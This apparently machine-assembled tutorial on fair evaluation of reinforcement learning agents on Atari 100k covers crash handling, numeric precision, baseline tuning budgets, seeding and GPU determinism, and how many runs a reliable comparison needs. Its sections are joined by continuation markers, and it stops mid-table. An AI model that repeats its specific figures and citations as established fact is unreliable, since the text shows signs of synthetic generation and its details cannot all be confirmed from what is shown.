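Researchers should decide how to handle crashed runs before the experiment starts. If they discard runs that produce NaNs and repeat them with a new seed, a format in which 10% of runs crash could look as good as one in which none do. It is better to report the crash rate and keep each failed run in the average, using the score of its last valid agent or of a random policy. Researchers should also log how often GradScaler skips an update, since skipped updates lower the replay ratio. An agent scheduled to make 12,500 updates in 100,000 steps would lose 4% of them if GradScaler skipped 500.

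This test is practical for a fast agent. Hafner and colleagues report that one DreamerV3 run on Atari 100k takes about 0.1 days on an A100 GPU. Testing three formats with five runs on each of 26 games would take 390 runs, or about 39 GPU-days. For DIAMOND, at 98 hours per run, the same experiment would take more than four years on one GPU.

A re-run should use the original agent's format if the code or configuration specifies it. Otherwise, mixed precision with fp32 weights is a reasonable choice for speed, and fp32 is safer for a small network. All agents in a comparison should use the same format unless one of them was designed for another. If a re-run in fp16 falls well below the published score, repeating a few games in fp32 takes little compute and can help check whether rounding is responsible before anything else is tuned.

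## Giving the baseline the same tuning and computing budget

A re-run with the right buffer size and numeric precision can still make a baseline look too weak if its other settings weren't chosen for the data budget. When Atari 100k was new, SimPLe beat a version of Rainbow that made very few updates, but Rainbow caught up once other researchers changed a few settings. Later experiments show that the best settings depend strongly on the game and the amount of data. A fair comparison therefore gives the baseline about as much tuning as the new method. It also accounts for computing time, because an agent can often raise its score by making more updates on the same data.

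### How Rainbow caught up with SimPLe

Kaiser and colleagues tuned Rainbow before comparing it with SimPLe. They tried 1-step and 3-step returns and let learning start after 500, 5,000 or 20,000 steps, training five agents on Pong for each of the six combinations. Agents with 3-step returns that started learning after 20,000 steps did best. But these agents trained for up to 1 million steps, so the late start used only 2% of the full run, whereas it would use 20% of a 100,000-step run. They also did not tune the number of updates per step. At Rainbow's usual rate of one update every four steps, the best configuration makes only 20,000 updates within the Atari 100k budget.

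Van Hasselt and colleagues explain in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* why SimPLe's lead surprised them. If a model reproduces every observed transition perfectly and the agent queries it only in states it has already seen, the resulting updates are identical to those from replay. An imperfect model used this way should not do better than replay, provided both agents make the same number of updates. In a small grid world, Q-learning improved at a similar rate with replay and with a learned model as the number of updates per step grew. The argument does not cover agents that use a model to plan ahead from the current state, which replay cannot do.

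Their adapted Rainbow, DER, reached SimPLe's performance after about 70,000 steps. At 100,000 steps its performance was about 25% higher than SimPLe's, and it scored higher on 17 of the 26 games, with five seeds per game.

OTR, which Kielak introduced in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, makes eight updates per step. It still waits 20,000 steps before learning, so it makes 640,000 updates in a run, 32 times as many as Kaiser and colleagues' Rainbow. OTR beat that Rainbow on all 26 games. The table gives human-normalized scores calculated from the raw and reference scores in Kielak's paper. These reference scores differ from the usual ones, so the normalized scores do not match those in other papers.

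| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, tuned by Kaiser and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| SimPLe | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| OTR | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Changing Rainbow's settings raised its median score by 0.18, while SimPLe's lead over the older Rainbow was only 0.08. SimPLe still has the higher mean score, but only because of Boxing and Crazy Climber. OTR also takes much less compute, finishing a run within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while the full version of SimPLe takes more than three weeks.

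Kielak attributes the improvement to the extra updates, but OTR also refreshes its target network more often and shortens its random exploration. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the extra updates.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that SimPLe was not an isolated case. Episodic Backward Update (EBU), a variant of DQN that learns from whole episodes, working backward from the end, had beaten standard DQN on 20 of 25 games after 2.5 million steps. Kielak gave DQN one update per step instead of one per four, along with similar changes to its other settings. EBU then beat DQN on only 14 of the 25 games.

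### Which settings carry over

In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) used about 108,000 training runs to test whether the best settings depend only on the algorithm, in which case one good search would be enough. They varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and DrQ(ε), including the learning rate, batch size and replay capacity, on the 26 games of Atari 100k with five seeds. They trained the agents for 100,000 steps and, with fewer hyperparameter values, for 40 million frames.

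For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values by final score in every setting and measured how far the ranks moved. If a hyperparameter has m values, the movement of one value is

(highest rank number − lowest rank number) / (m − 1),

and the hyperparameter's score is the average movement over its values. A score of 0 means that the ranking never changes. Suppose three learning rates rank 1, 2, 3 on one game and 3, 2, 1 on another. Their movements are 1, 0 and 1, so the score is 0.67. Values whose results overlap share an average rank, which reduces the effect of noise.

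The best settings mostly carried over between DER and DrQ(ε), with scores below 0.5 for every hyperparameter. Both are Q-learning agents that make the same number of updates, so this result is weak evidence about whether DER's settings would work well for other agents, such as a world model like DreamerV3.

The hyperparameter settings mostly did not carry over between data budgets. The number of updates per step and Adam's ε most needed retuning. The result for ε surprised Obando-Ceron and colleagues because ε is mainly meant to prevent numerical problems. Someone re-running a baseline might well leave it untuned.

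The effect of batch size also depends on the training budget. In *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro found that smaller batches made little difference to DER, SPR and DrQ(ε) at 100,000 steps but a much larger difference at 30 million frames. Tuning batch size only at the smaller budget would therefore have missed the gain.

Settings transferred least well between games. In the 2024 study's 40-million-frame runs, the ranking of batch sizes could reverse completely from one game to another, as it did between Kangaroo and Gopher. Some of this variation may be noise, since five seeds are few for ranking settings on a single game. But the result is a good reason to distrust the common practice of tuning on three to five games, and Kaiser and colleagues used only one in their Rainbow search.

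### Do rankings at 200 million frames mislead?

*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) argues that the problem goes beyond tuning to the choice of baseline. Researchers on Atari 100k chose Rainbow and its relatives because these agents were the best at 200 million frames. Korkmaz argues that this ranking gives no information about which algorithm is best with little data, and that the choice led a line of research to wrong conclusions.

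The theoretical part concerns agents that estimate values with a linear function of d features. Regret is the total reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy, while it learns. For the best algorithm, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over K episodes of fixed length grows like

d · √K + √d · I · K,

where I measures how badly the features can represent the true values. The first term is the cost of learning d numbers from limited data. The second is the cost of an imperfect representation, which more data cannot remove. Compare a small model with d = 25 and I = 0.02 and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001:

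| Episodes | Regret, small model | Regret, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 10,100 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,079,000 | 416,000 |

The small model is better with little data and worse with a lot. Korkmaz proves that such reversals exist for suitable problems, but not that they are common or that they occur between neural-network agents on Atari.

Korkmaz trained seven Q-learning agents on Atari 100k with the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper. Dueling DQN, from 2016, estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. C51, QR-DQN and IQN predict a distribution of returns, and agents of this type performed best at 200 million frames.

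| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| DQN with prioritized replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

Dueling DQN has by far the best median and 20th percentile, but Double DQN and C51 have slightly higher means. IQN is a more complex distributional agent than C51 and did worse on all three statistics, which fits Korkmaz's claim that complex agents need more data.

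DrQ adds image augmentation to a dueling network, but its original paper compared it with DER and OTR, reporting gains of 82% and 35%, and not with dueling DQN. Korkmaz reports that the gain over dueling DQN is only 11%, and that dueling DQN is 15% better than DrQ as re-run by Agarwal and colleagues. These results are a strong argument for comparing an agent with the algorithm it extends, but weaker evidence that augmentation doesn't help. Schwarzer and colleagues report that DrQ(ε), the version with the standard rates of random actions, has a median score of 0.313 and a mean of 0.465 over 100 runs per game. Both are well above the scores of dueling DQN. The comparison is rough, because the runs use different code and dueling DQN might also improve with fewer random actions.

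The shared hyperparameters limit the conclusion about distributional agents too. DrQ's settings were chosen for a dueling network, and C51 might do better with others. DER, which also predicts a distribution of returns, has a median of 0.189, twice that of C51 in Korkmaz's table, although it also has other components. In the comparison with SimPLe, Rainbow did badly at 100,000 steps largely because of its settings, and part of the change in ranking that Korkmaz attributes to algorithms could have the same cause. The experiments still show that the best agent at 200 million frames is a poor choice as the only baseline for a small budget.

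### The authors' settings or common settings

Anyone who re-runs a baseline must decide whether to keep its original settings or use the same settings for every agent. The original settings are the ones its authors tested, and a re-run with them can be checked against the published score. Keeping them also preserves choices that belong to the method, such as a long return or a particular image size. But if the agents being compared then differ in resolution, discount and number of updates, we can't tell which difference caused a gap in their scores.

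Common settings remove these other differences. But they usually come from the new agent, often after months of tuning, so they may suit it better than the baseline. Settings carry over poorly, so using them without retuning the baseline can put it at a real disadvantage.

Pan and Schölkopf used common settings for both agents in most of their June 2026 comparison with DreamerV3. They gave DreamerV3 the same number of updates as their own agent and lowered its image resolution to 80 × 80 pixels, the closest its preset network allows to their 84 × 84. They also limited it to the actions that have an effect in each game and lowered its discount factor to 0.99. The preset network has 50 million parameters, about as many as their largest agent.

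Some of these changes probably help and others probably hurt. A smaller action set should make learning easier, and more updates often help. A lower resolution can hide small objects. The lower discount gives distant rewards less weight. With a discount of 0.99, a reward 300 steps ahead, or 20 seconds of play, counts for 5% of its value. With 0.997, the final value in BBF, it counts for 41%. The lower discount could hurt in games where the reward for an action comes late, but it can also make learning more stable.

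The net effect of the changes is unknown because Pan and Schölkopf report no run of DreamerV3 with its default settings. Their results against the modified version support the claim that their agent learns well under these particular conditions, but showing that it beats DreamerV3 as designed would also require running the default agent. Running it on all 47 games with five seeds would take 235 runs. If each took 18 hours, like a run of their own largest agent, the total would be 4,230 hours on H100 GPUs. Running it on only ten of the games would take about a fifth of that time and would reveal any large drop in performance from the changes.

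Their comparison with Rainbow has a different weakness. They matched Rainbow's scores from 200 million frames of training with a tenth of the data, but Schmidt and Schmied's larger, retuned Rainbow had already come close to the original's median with a twentieth. The fractions are not directly comparable because the two studies use different scoring rules, but better settings and a larger network can also achieve part of the saving over the original Rainbow.

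### BBF at two updates per step

A lack of computing time can also force a change in settings. Feigenbaum and colleagues had to re-run BBF at two updates per step instead of eight, and got an IQM of 0.84 instead of the published 1.045. Schwarzer and colleagues had expected that many users would not have the computing power for eight updates, so they also tested BBF at two. They show those results in charts but do not print the IQM. They state that BBF's score grows with the replay ratio (the number of updates per step) and stays about 0.45 above that of its predecessor, SR-SPR, at every ratio. They do not say how much of the 0.205 gap between the two BBF scores the lower ratio should explain.

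BBF's average raw score in the new runs is below the published average on 23 of the 26 games, all except Crazy Climber, Frostbite and Qbert. On James Bond and Chopper Command, it is about half the published average. Bad luck on a few games would not produce such a consistent shortfall. Fewer updates are the obvious explanation, but a difference in the code could also be the cause.

Changing the replay ratio also changes the effect of other settings. BBF partly resets its network every 40,000 updates, or every 5,000 steps at eight updates per step and every 20,000 steps at two. Schwarzer and colleagues also found that weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, helped more at higher replay ratios, so their chosen value may not be the best for a run with fewer updates. Feigenbaum and colleagues kept all of BBF's other settings, so their baseline is BBF with less computation and no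 new tuning.

The comparison between BBF and MeanQ-BBF, an ensemble of five BBF networks, is fair in that both agents made two updates per step with nearly the same settings. It is less fair in computing time, because MeanQ-BBF needed 8.11 times as many GPU-hours. Schwarzer and colleagues report that a run at eight updates per step takes 10 hours on half an A100, and that 40,000 steps at two updates per step take one hour. A full run at eight updates per step should therefore take about four times as long as one at two.

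| Agent | Updates per step | Cost relative to BBF at two updates | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF, new runs | 2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2 | 8.1 | 0.96 |
| Scaled BBF | 2 | 14.0 | 0.72 |
| BBF, published score | 8 | about 4 | 1.045 |

Plain BBF at eight updates per step uses about half as much computing time as MeanQ-BBF at two, and its published score is higher. Someone with a fixed amount of computing time might therefore do better by giving BBF more updates than by training five copies. This conclusion is tentative because the published score comes from other runs, and MeanQ-BBF might also improve at eight updates, as its authors expect. The new runs test only whether the ensemble helps when the number of updates per step is the same.

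Scaled BBF, a single network about as large as the whole ensemble, is a weaker baseline. Feigenbaum and colleagues only made BBF's layers five times as wide. Its low score shows that widening alone hurts, but not how well a large network would do with its own learning rate, weight decay and reset schedule. MeanQ-BBF's 34% lead over Scaled BBF therefore probably overstates the advantage of an ensemble over a single large network.

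Running plain BBF at eight updates as well would have added only about 17% to the total compute, since the three agents together used about 23 times as much as BBF at two updates. Those runs would also have shown whether the code reproduces the published 1.045.

### Sharing the tuning budget

The simplest fair rule is to give every algorithm the same number of tuning trials, where a trial tests one configuration on all the tuning games. Informal trials during the new method's development count too, so if researchers tested 20 versions of their agent, the baseline should also get 20 trials. One of these should use the baseline's published configuration, so that tuning can only replace it with one that did better on the tuning games.

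The trials must also cover the right settings. Kaiser and colleagues trained 30 Rainbow agents, but their search still missed the number of updates per step. For a new data budget, a search should first cover that number, Adam's ε and the length of the returns. Researchers should write down the search ranges for every algorithm before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to extend the search for the new agent when it falls behind.

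Two algorithms given the same number of tuning trials can use very different amounts of computing time. In the time one SimPLe run takes, a researcher could run OTR more than 20 times. When run times differ this much, it is reasonable to give both algorithms the same number of GPU-hours, which allows the faster one more trials. The paper should state whether it matched trials or GPU-hours and list the GPU-hours per run.

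The tuning games should not be among the test games. Atari has 29 commonly used games outside Atari 100k, and Schwarzer and colleagues used them to check BBF's design. Removing any one of the components they tested lowered the score on these games too. Many of them are hard, however, and a game where every configuration scores near zero doesn't help choose between configurations. It is better to pick around ten on which the baseline learns something within 100,000 steps. The settings that win there may not be the best for the 26 test games, but this disadvantage applies to every algorithm.

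Each algorithm then gets one configuration for all 26 games, because picking the best one per game inflates the score. Even this modest tuning takes more compute than the final test. A DER run at 100,000 steps takes two to four hours on a P100, an older data-center GPU. Testing ten configurations on ten games with three seeds takes 300 runs, or 600 to 1,200 GPU-hours, while the final test with five seeds on 26 games takes 130 runs. A group without enough compute can test fewer configurations, as long as it does the same for its own method.

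The final table should include the baseline twice, once with its authors' settings and once with the common or newly tuned ones. If the new method beats both, the choice of settings matters little. If it beats only one, the paper should say which and limit its claim accordingly. If the budget covers only one version, common settings are better for showing that a particular component helps, and the authors' settings are better for showing that a new agent outperforms an existing one.

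## Controlling seeds and other sources of randomness

Two runs of a baseline with identical settings rarely get the same score, because the agent uses random numbers throughout training. A random seed fixes these numbers, but runs with the same seed often still end with different scores because the seed does not control the order in which a GPU does its arithmetic. Researchers can often make a run repeat exactly, which slows training but helps them find bugs. But a fair comparison depends on how the algorithm would do with other seeds, which an exact repeat doesn't show.

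### What a seed controls

A random number generator is a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. An Atari agent uses these sequences to set the network's initial weights, choose random actions during exploration and draw batches from the replay buffer. The environment uses them for sticky actions and to choose how many no-ops to run at the start of a game.

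The random numbers in a run usually come from several generators, including separate ones in Python, NumPy and PyTorch. In Gymnasium, a common software interface between agents and environments, each environment also has its own generator, which takes its seed when the environment resets. The object that picks random actions needs a separate seed. If only PyTorch is seeded, the other generators can still produce different numbers in each run.

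In the robot simulator ManiSkill, a user can pass a single number as the seed for many parallel environments. According to ManiSkill's *Reproducibility and Random Number Generation*, this number directly seeds only the first environment, and the others get random seeds derived from it. For complete reproducibility, the user has to pass a list with one seed per environment.

Sharing one random number generator across all parts of a program is also risky. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, gives the example of two agents with different network sizes in Puddle World, a simple navigation task. Both use seed 0, but the larger network needs more random numbers for its initial weights, so the generator is at a different point in its sequence when the environment picks a starting position. The two agents therefore start in different places. Separate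 generators for the agent and the environment prevent this.

The table lists the main sources of variation and what it takes to fix each one.

| Source | Does a seed fix it? | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, exploration, batch sampling | Yes | A seed for every generator |
| Sticky actions, no-ops | Yes | A seed for the environment itself |
| Parallel environments | Partly | One seed per environment and a fixed order for storing their results |
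| Order of GPU arithmetic | No | Deterministic operations |
| Choice of GPU algorithm | No | No automatic speed tests |
| Library versions, GPU model | No | The same software and hardware |

### Why the order of additions matters

Computers round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a program might add 1, 0.00000005 and 0.00000005 in fp32, where the next value above 1 is about 1.00000012. If it adds the first small number to 1, it gets 1.00000005, which rounds back to 1, and adding the second gives 1 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0000001, and adding 1 gives 1.0000001, which rounds up to 1.00000012.

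A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change. The documentation of OpenXLA, the project behind the compiler that the JAX framework uses, describes two ways this happens. In some operations, many threads add their results to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. The compiler also times several algorithms for the same calculation and keeps the fastest. Small changes in GPU temperature or clock speed can change which algorithm is fastest, and a different algorithm may add the numbers in a different order. PyTorch can run similar speed tests for convolutions.

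These errors affect only the last digits, but training can amplify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of a network's initial weights produced a very different final model. Reinforcement learning amplifies the errors further because one changed action also changes the data the agent later trains on. The same happens with the rounding errors of 16-bit formats.

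### How much each source matters

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of each source of randomness separately. They wrote a deterministic version of DQN with a separate random number generator for each source, and confirmed that separate runs produced identical weights. They then trained six groups of five agents on Breakout for 20 million time steps, varying nothing in one group and a single source in each of the others. They tested every agent on 100 episodes without random actions, so that differences in score came from the trained networks.

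| What varied between the five runs | Average final score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Batch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |

GPU arithmetic alone produced a spread of 12.4% among the five agents that had the same initial weights and random numbers. Their experiences were identical for tens of thousands of steps, until rounding differences changed an action and their scores drifted apart. The sticky-action group is not directly comparable with the others because its agents trained and played in a harder version of the game.

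Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which is about 7% to 36% for GPU arithmetic. The order of the middle rows is therefore uncertain. Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference between the spreads for exploration and initial weights, and the difference between initial weights and GPU arithmetic was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

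An Atari 100k agent may diverge earlier than this DQN did. BBF, for example, usually makes 32 times as many updates per step, which gives rounding errors more chances to build up.

### Runs that share a seed

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a seed determines the score on Atari 100k. They trained DER twice on the same 100 seeds, fixing the Python, NumPy and JAX random number generators each time. The correlation between the two sets of scores was quite small, which they attribute to GPU arithmetic.

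Lin, Yeh and Kao (November 2026) found a similar effect in finance. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, they trained a PPO agent to invest in Taiwanese shares using 100 different seeds, and also ran one seed five times on the same device. Those five runs started from bit-identical weights, but their test-period returns ranged from 83 percentage points below a buy-and-hold strategy to 307 points above it.

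Lin and colleagues report that this interval contains 70% of the range of all 100 seeds, and 72% for the validation period. This probably means that about 70 of the 100 results lie inside the interval. It can't refer to the full width of the range, because one of the 100 agents returned 2,222%, compared with 240% for buy-and-hold. If so, the repeats varied about as much as runs with different seeds would, because the lowest and highest of five independent results enclose two thirds of all possible results on average, whatever the distribution. With only one seed repeated, however, the seed could still have a modest effect.

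The cause is probably the order of GPU arithmetic, which Lin and colleagues say they could keep constant, though this would be slower. They suggest that tiny differences change which 15 shares the agent buys, and therefore its training data, but they did not measure this.

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) showed in *GzDRL* that reinforcement learning runs in a robot simulator can give identical results. They trained a PPO agent to make a simulated drone hover, using eight parallel environments and 500,000 steps per run. Five runs with the same seed produced identical network weights at every checkpoint, and all scored 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the mean.

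Much of the work went into the environment. Robot simulators often exchange messages with the agent through separate software with varying delays, so the same action can take effect at different moments. GzDRL removes the variable delay by running the agent and the simulator in one process. The result comes from one simple task in which the agent received numbers such as position and speed. Haridevan and colleagues do not extend their guarantee to camera images, so the result doesn't show that training an image-based Atari agent would be as easy to repeat.

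### How much results vary between seeds

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the variation between seeds on a larger scale. They trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, and DQN and Rainbow on five Atari games with sticky actions, with 100 runs per algorithm and task. They scored each run by its average return over all of training.

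A statistical test rejected a normal distribution for the scores of PPO and SAC in about two thirds of cases. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of PPO runs failed and the rest succeeded. The failed runs fell outside the usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. At this failure rate, a researcher who trained three agents would see no failures about a third of the time.

On Atari, the middle 90% of DQN's scores covered 17% of the possible range on average, and Rainbow's covered 14%. Rainbow was still clearly better, since its 5th percentile (48.8%) was above DQN's 95th percentile (28.4%), averaged over the five games. These agents trained for 50 million steps, 500 times the Atari 100k budget, so the percentages do not carry over directly, but they show that scores can still vary after long training.

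### A procedure for repeatable runs

1. **Seed every generator.** This includes Python, NumPy, the deep learning framework, the environment, the object that picks random actions and the replay buffer's sampler. Some code creates its own NumPy generator, which ignores the global NumPy seed. It is best to give the training and test environments separate generators, so that extra test episodes do not change the training run. The environment should receive its seed only at the first reset, because passing the same seed at every reset repeats the same random events in each episode.

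2. **Turn on deterministic operations.** PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) recommends `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, which selects repeatable algorithms and stops with an error if none exists. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` turns off the speed tests for convolutions. In JAX, the compiler flag `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` does both jobs.

3. **Record the software and hardware.** The log should include the code version, the exact command, the versions of the framework, GPU libraries and Atari emulator, and the model and number of GPUs. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across its own releases or between a CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* promises them only for the same GPU architecture, library versions and number of GPUs. Nagarajan and colleagues also got different learning curves when they ran their deterministic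 DQN on two machines.

4. **Run one seed twice.** The two runs should be separate processes, and the test should compare network weights as well as scores. Rounding differences appear in the weights long before they change an action. A run of 10,000 steps on one game is usually long enough, since an agent such as DrQ starts learning after 1,600.

If the two runs differ, where they first differ helps locate the cause. If the weights differ before training starts, the generator for the initial weights was probably not seeded. If the weights match but the first transitions differ, the likely cause is the environment or exploration. If the transitions match but the weights differ after the first update, the cause is either batch sampling or GPU arithmetic, and comparing the sampled transitions' positions in the replay buffer shows which.

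PyTorch's "warn only" option does not guarantee repeatable results, because it prints a warning when an operation is not repeatable but may run it anyway. With this option, PyTorch's fast routines for attention, the main operation in transformers, remain non-repeatable during training. This could affect world models such as STORM if the PyTorch version uses these routines. Recurrent networks can also be non-repeatable with some versions of Nvidia's software, which is worth checking in any re-implementation of DreamerV3.

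Deterministic operations are often slower. The verl guide *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* gives a typical slowdown of 10–30% and recommends full determinism only for debugging, regression tests and research. verl is a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, so the slowdown for a small Atari network could be quite different, and it makes sense to time a short run first.

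### What an exact repeat can show

An exact repeat is most useful while someone is changing code. Suppose a researcher rewrites the replay buffer to store each image only once, which should save memory without changing the training data. With deterministic operations and the same seed, the old and new versions should produce identical weights. If they don't, the rewrite changed more than memory use. Without determinism, the researcher would have to compare average scores over many runs and could easily miss a small bug.

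Exact repetition also makes rare failures easier to study. If a run crashes after 80,000 steps, rerunning it with the same seed will reproduce the crash, so the researcher can inspect the network just before it happens.

An exactly reproducible score may not be typical. In the Breakout experiment, the five identical agents scored 146.7 with a standard deviation of zero, but the four groups that each varied one source of randomness in the same version of the game averaged between 108.6 and 132.8. A reader who saw only the identical runs would get a precise number that is probably too high for the algorithm. For the same reason, five runs with one seed are not five independent runs. Even when GPU arithmetic makes them differ, they share the same initial weights, and varying those weights caused the largest relative spread in that experiment.

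The final experiments therefore don't need deterministic operations. It is reasonable to use them for the tests above and then train with the faster settings, as long as those settings are the same for every agent in the comparison.

### Choosing seeds

Researchers should choose the seeds before they see any results. Any seeds are fine, such as 0 to 4. If they have time for more runs later, they can add seeds 5 to 9 and report all ten.

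Researchers may be tempted to drop runs that went badly, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) notes that several papers reported only the best of their runs. It also shows how much the choice of seeds can matter. In one experiment, two groups of five runs trained the same agent on a running task, with identical settings except for the seeds. A statistical test found a significant difference between the groups' average learning curves (p = 0.0016). Not every split of the ten runs would give this result, but a researcher who could choose the split could make the same algorithm appear better in one group than in the other.

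*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls the deliberate version of this "seed hacking". If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, dropping the worst of five runs raises the expected average by 0.29σ, and reporting the best five of ten raises it by 0.74σ. The effect can be larger on a game such as Freeway. If three of five agents learn to cross the road and score 30 while the other two score 0, dropping the two failures raises the average from 18 to 30.

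A bad run is part of how the algorithm behaves and shouldn't be dismissed as an unlucky seed. The DER experiment shows that a seed is often not reliably good or bad, because repeating it gives a different score. Researchers should replace a run only when it failed for a reason unrelated to learning, such as a power cut or a full disk.

Seeds used for tuning need to be separate from those used for the final test. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used in the search, so a configuration may win because it suits those seeds. In a five-seed search by Lin and colleagues, the best new configuration beat the original by 13.4 points, but running the original again produced an apparent gain of 8.2 points. The new configuration still did better on validation data when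 they trained it with 100 seeds, so part of the gain was real.

*TANDEM* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, is an example of a seed plan fixed in advance. It uses one set of environment seeds for training, another for validation and a third, numbered 201 to 300, for the reported scores. Every method gets the same seeds. But the paper trains each method only once, with the seed for initial weights and action sampling fixed at 42. As the paper notes, its statistical test on 100 episodes can therefore show that one trained agent is better than another, but not that the method would be better again if retrained with a different seed.

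### Pairing seeds between algorithms

If two algorithms use the same seeds, a researcher can compare them seed by seed. This helps when the same seeds tend to be good or bad for both. With n seeds, the variance of the average difference between algorithms A and B is

(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρ · σ_A · σ_B) / n,

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of their scores and ρ is the correlation between scores with the same seed. With equal standard deviations, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 90%, so ten times fewer runs give the same precision. A correlation of 0.1 reduces it by only 10%, and a negative correlation increases it.

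Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 for same-seed runs of a simulated economy with and without a basic income. With 22 seeds, the paired analysis gave an interval of −0.052 to −0.027 for the change in wealth inequality, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the simulated government settles on, and that adding a basic income rarely changes this.

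Pairing runs by seed probably helps little on Atari 100k. Two sets of DER runs with the same seeds correlated little, and runs of two different algorithms should correlate even less. Deterministic operations would not help much, because the two algorithms' training data soon diverge. Pairing can even make a small experiment less precise. With five runs per agent and no correlation, a 95% confidence interval based on the paired differences is about 20% wider than the standard unpaired interval, because the paired method has fewer independent data points from which to estimate the variance.

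Using the same list of seeds for every algorithm is still a good habit because it makes it harder to choose favourable seeds for one of them. A researcher can calculate the correlation from the results and use the paired method only if it is clearly positive, but with five seeds that estimate is very unreliable. It is therefore safer to treat Atari 100k runs as independent unless a larger set of runs shows otherwise.

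## How many runs are needed, and when a difference is real

Most Atari 100k papers train each agent five times per game. The average of five runs can differ a lot from the agent's average over many runs, so a small lead may disappear in a re-run. To measure the size of this effect, Agarwal and colleagues trained six agents 100 times each on every game. They also proposed better ways to summarize and compare scores, including the interquartile mean (IQM), which many later papers use.

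### The study with 100 runs per game

Agarwal and colleagues tested five published agents (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) and DrQ(ε), the variant of DrQ with the standard rates of random actions. They trained each agent 100 times on each of 26 games, for a total of 15,600 runs, and each run took three to five hours on a P100 GPU. They scored each run by its average return over 100 test episodes after training. They also trained DER another 100 times per game to get a more precise reference, which raised the total to 18,200 runs and roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

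They then simulated experiments with fewer runs. For five runs, they drew five of an agent's 100 scores at random for each game and calculated the median human-normalized score over the 26 games. They repeated the draw 100,000 times to measure how much the median varies by chance alone, and did the same for other numbers of runs from 3 to 100.

The published medians came from five runs for DER, OTR and DrQ, ten for SPR and 20 for CURL. Some were far above or below the median expected for that number of runs. OTR's published score is higher than DER's, but DER may be the better agent. On Atari 100k, comparing medians reliably took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

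In another test, Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage, so they knew the true gain. Using medians, they needed about 25 runs per game to establish a 25% gain and 100 runs to establish a 10% gain. When they left the scores unchanged, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. A 15% lead in the median from five runs is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

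### Why the median needs so many runs

To get the usual median, researchers average the runs on each game, sort the 26 averages and take the midpoint of the 13th and 14th. The result depends directly on only two games, so an agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it.

The median is also biased when there are few runs, so it is wrong on average and not just noisy. Suppose an agent always scores 0.2 on one game and 1.0 on another, and on a third it scores either 0 or 0.6 with equal probability. The true averages are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.3, so the true median is 0.3. With one run per game, the median is either 0.2 or 0.6, or 0.4 on average. It is too high on average because the game with a score of 0.2 keeps the median from falling as far below 0.3 as it can rise above it. The expected median is 0.35 with two runs per game and 0.32 with five.

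SPR's expected median score differs by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of its average lead over DrQ(ε). The size and direction of this bias depend on the agent, so giving two agents the same number of runs does not cancel it.

### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend the IQM, which averages the middle half of the pooled scores. The table shows an invented example with three games and four runs.

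| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
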